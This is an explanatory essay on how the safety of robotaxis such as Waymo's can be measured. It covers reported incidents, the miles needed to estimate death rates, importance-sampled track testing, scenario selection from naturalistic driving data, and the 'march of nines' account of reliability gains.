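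Expansion may not have caused this, since Phoenix has school buses too. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, so the district may have found a fault that was already present elsewhere. None of the reported passes injured anyone, so they did not count against Waymo in a comparison of crashes, which could have revealed the problem only after a car hit a child.

That January, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened another investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child had minor injuries. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted better than a person would have, but that doesn't tell us whether a careful driver would have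 been going 17 mph past a school at drop-off time.

Moving to a new city can expose self-driving cars to new objects as well as new events. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The company traced the crash to a model that used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the rear of the bus would be, and the software rejected lidar readings that showed the correct position. Cummings points out that a fleet trained in a city with one type of bus could have the same problem when it moves to a city with another.

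### How many miles a death rate needs

Waymo's record is long enough to show fewer injuries than human drivers cause, but deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the death rate r and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is about

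exp(−rn).

For 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below the human one, this chance has to be no more than 5% when r is the human rate. That gives

n = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

This applies the 3/n rule in reverse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance, and would have to drive further if there were a single death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers.

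A fleet exactly as deadly as American drivers in general would have had 1.4 deaths on average over the 127 million miles in Waymo's figures, and a one-in-four chance of none. So even a record with no deaths over that distance would have been weak evidence that Waymo's fleet was less deadly. Serious injuries are common enough to compare, and fewer of them probably means fewer deaths, but this infers the risk of fatal crashes from crashes of a different kind.

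A commercial fleet of two thousand cars averaging 150 miles a day could cover the distance in about two and a half years. The public would be using the cars throughout that time, before the evidence was complete, and the data would come from a mixture of software versions and cities. If each update might change the death rate, the miles driven before it are only indirect evidence about the updated cars.

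### Making dangerous events common

Most of those miles are uneventful, so researchers have looked for ways to skip them. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues described one in *Nature* in 2023. They put a real car on a test track at the University of Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning controlled when one of the virtual drivers did something dangerous. This can reduce the miles needed by 99.99%, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*. A reduction of that size would cut 275 million miles to 27,500.

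A car surrounded by terrible drivers will crash more often than it would on a normal road. The researchers can correct for this because they know how much more likely they made each event. If p(x) is the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over n test encounters is

(1/n) × Σ crashᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where crashᵢ is 1 if the car crashed in encounter i and 0 otherwise. Each crash counts for less the more the test exaggerated the situation that led to it. On average, the q in the weight cancels the q in the sampling:

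Σ_x q(x) × crash(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ_x p(x) × crash(x),

which is the rate on real roads.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per 100,000 encounters. If the virtual drivers cut in dangerously in half of 1,000 test encounters, the car will crash about 50 times. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the tester gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again one per 100,000. To see 50 crashes in ordinary traffic, the tester would need about five million encounters.

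The estimate is unbiased only if every situation that can cause a crash on the road has some chance of occurring in the test. If the virtual town has no school buses, q is zero for every situation with a school bus, and the formula leaves those situations out without any warning. A milder problem arises when the test makes a dangerous situation rarer than it is in real driving. Suppose low sun affects 1% of real encounters but only one in 10,000 test encounters. The formula is still correct on average, because any crash in low sun would count 100 times. But about nine in ten tests with 1,000 encounters would include no low sun, so their estimates would be too low.

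The probabilities assumed for real traffic must also be right. If drivers cut in twice as often as the tester assumes, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. Liu's team takes its probabilities from recorded traffic, but recordings contain few of the rare events that matter most.

Finally, the car must behave in the test as it would on the road. A virtual car reflects no light or laser pulses, so software has to tell the real car where the virtual one is. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the real car's sensors would have detected it. Bates explains in *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* that the researchers mainly varied moving objects and the shape of the road, though they could extend the method to conditions such as weather. The 99.99% saving applies to crashes caused by the kinds of events they varied, and not to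 those caused by fog, for example.

### Choosing what to test

A team at Virginia Tech that includes Guo studied which situations a test should include. Their study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, began with recordings of 33 million miles of ordinary people's driving from cameras and other sensors. The team drew about 300,000 random segments, covering some 31,000 miles, and weighted the dangerous ones differently from everyday driving. From these they selected a small set of cases to represent the whole. A tester can then put an automated system through the same cases the human drivers faced and compare its performance with the human average.

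This deals with part of the selection bias that Guo describes, because these cases come from wherever people drove rather than from the streets a robotaxi company chose. It also allows a comparison without waiting for crashes.

The cases can be no more varied than the driving they came from. At the national rate, thirty-three million miles of driving would involve about a third of a death, so the collection provides plenty of evidence about near misses and minor crashes but hardly any about fatal ones. It also contains only situations that human drivers got into, which excludes problems such as a robotaxi waiting at a dark junction for a remote worker to answer. Guo's team suggests using generative models to create rare or unseen situations, but then someone has to estimate how often those situations occur in real driving.

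### Does each nine cost the same?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, has a simple account of why the road from the first demonstrations took so long. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he called it a "march of nines". Getting a system to work 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second, and so on, and each takes about as much work as the last. If c is the cost of one nine, the cost of reducing the failure rate to f is

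c × log₁₀(1/f).

On this view, a system that works in 99% of cases is only a third of the way to 99.9999%, though it would look almost finished in a demonstration. Karpathy recalled taking a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thinking the technology was very close.

Waymo's history roughly fits this pattern. Its public service without safety drivers began about six years after that ride, and problems such as the school buses were still appearing five years later. NVIDIA's lane-keeping system also improved this way. Over several years, the distance between highway interventions rose from about 10 km to about 500 km, a gain of 1.7 nines.

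Waymo's faster expansion doesn't show that each additional nine of reliability takes less work than the last. Nearly four years passed between its public openings in Phoenix and San Francisco, but only five months between San Francisco and Los Angeles. A company can expand faster because its software needs less adjustment in each city, or because it has more money, while its failure rate stays the same.

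Testing Karpathy's claim would take a series of failure rates, measured the same way under the same conditions, and a record of the engineering effort behind each improvement. Waymo publishes crash data but no matching record of effort. A fall in crashes could also come partly from remote workers, who can tell a stuck car which lane to take. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure of whether Waymo and its rival Zoox succeed over the next ten years. A fleet that crashed half as often but requested help twice as often would be safer on an ordinary day but more likely to come to a standstill in the next power cut.
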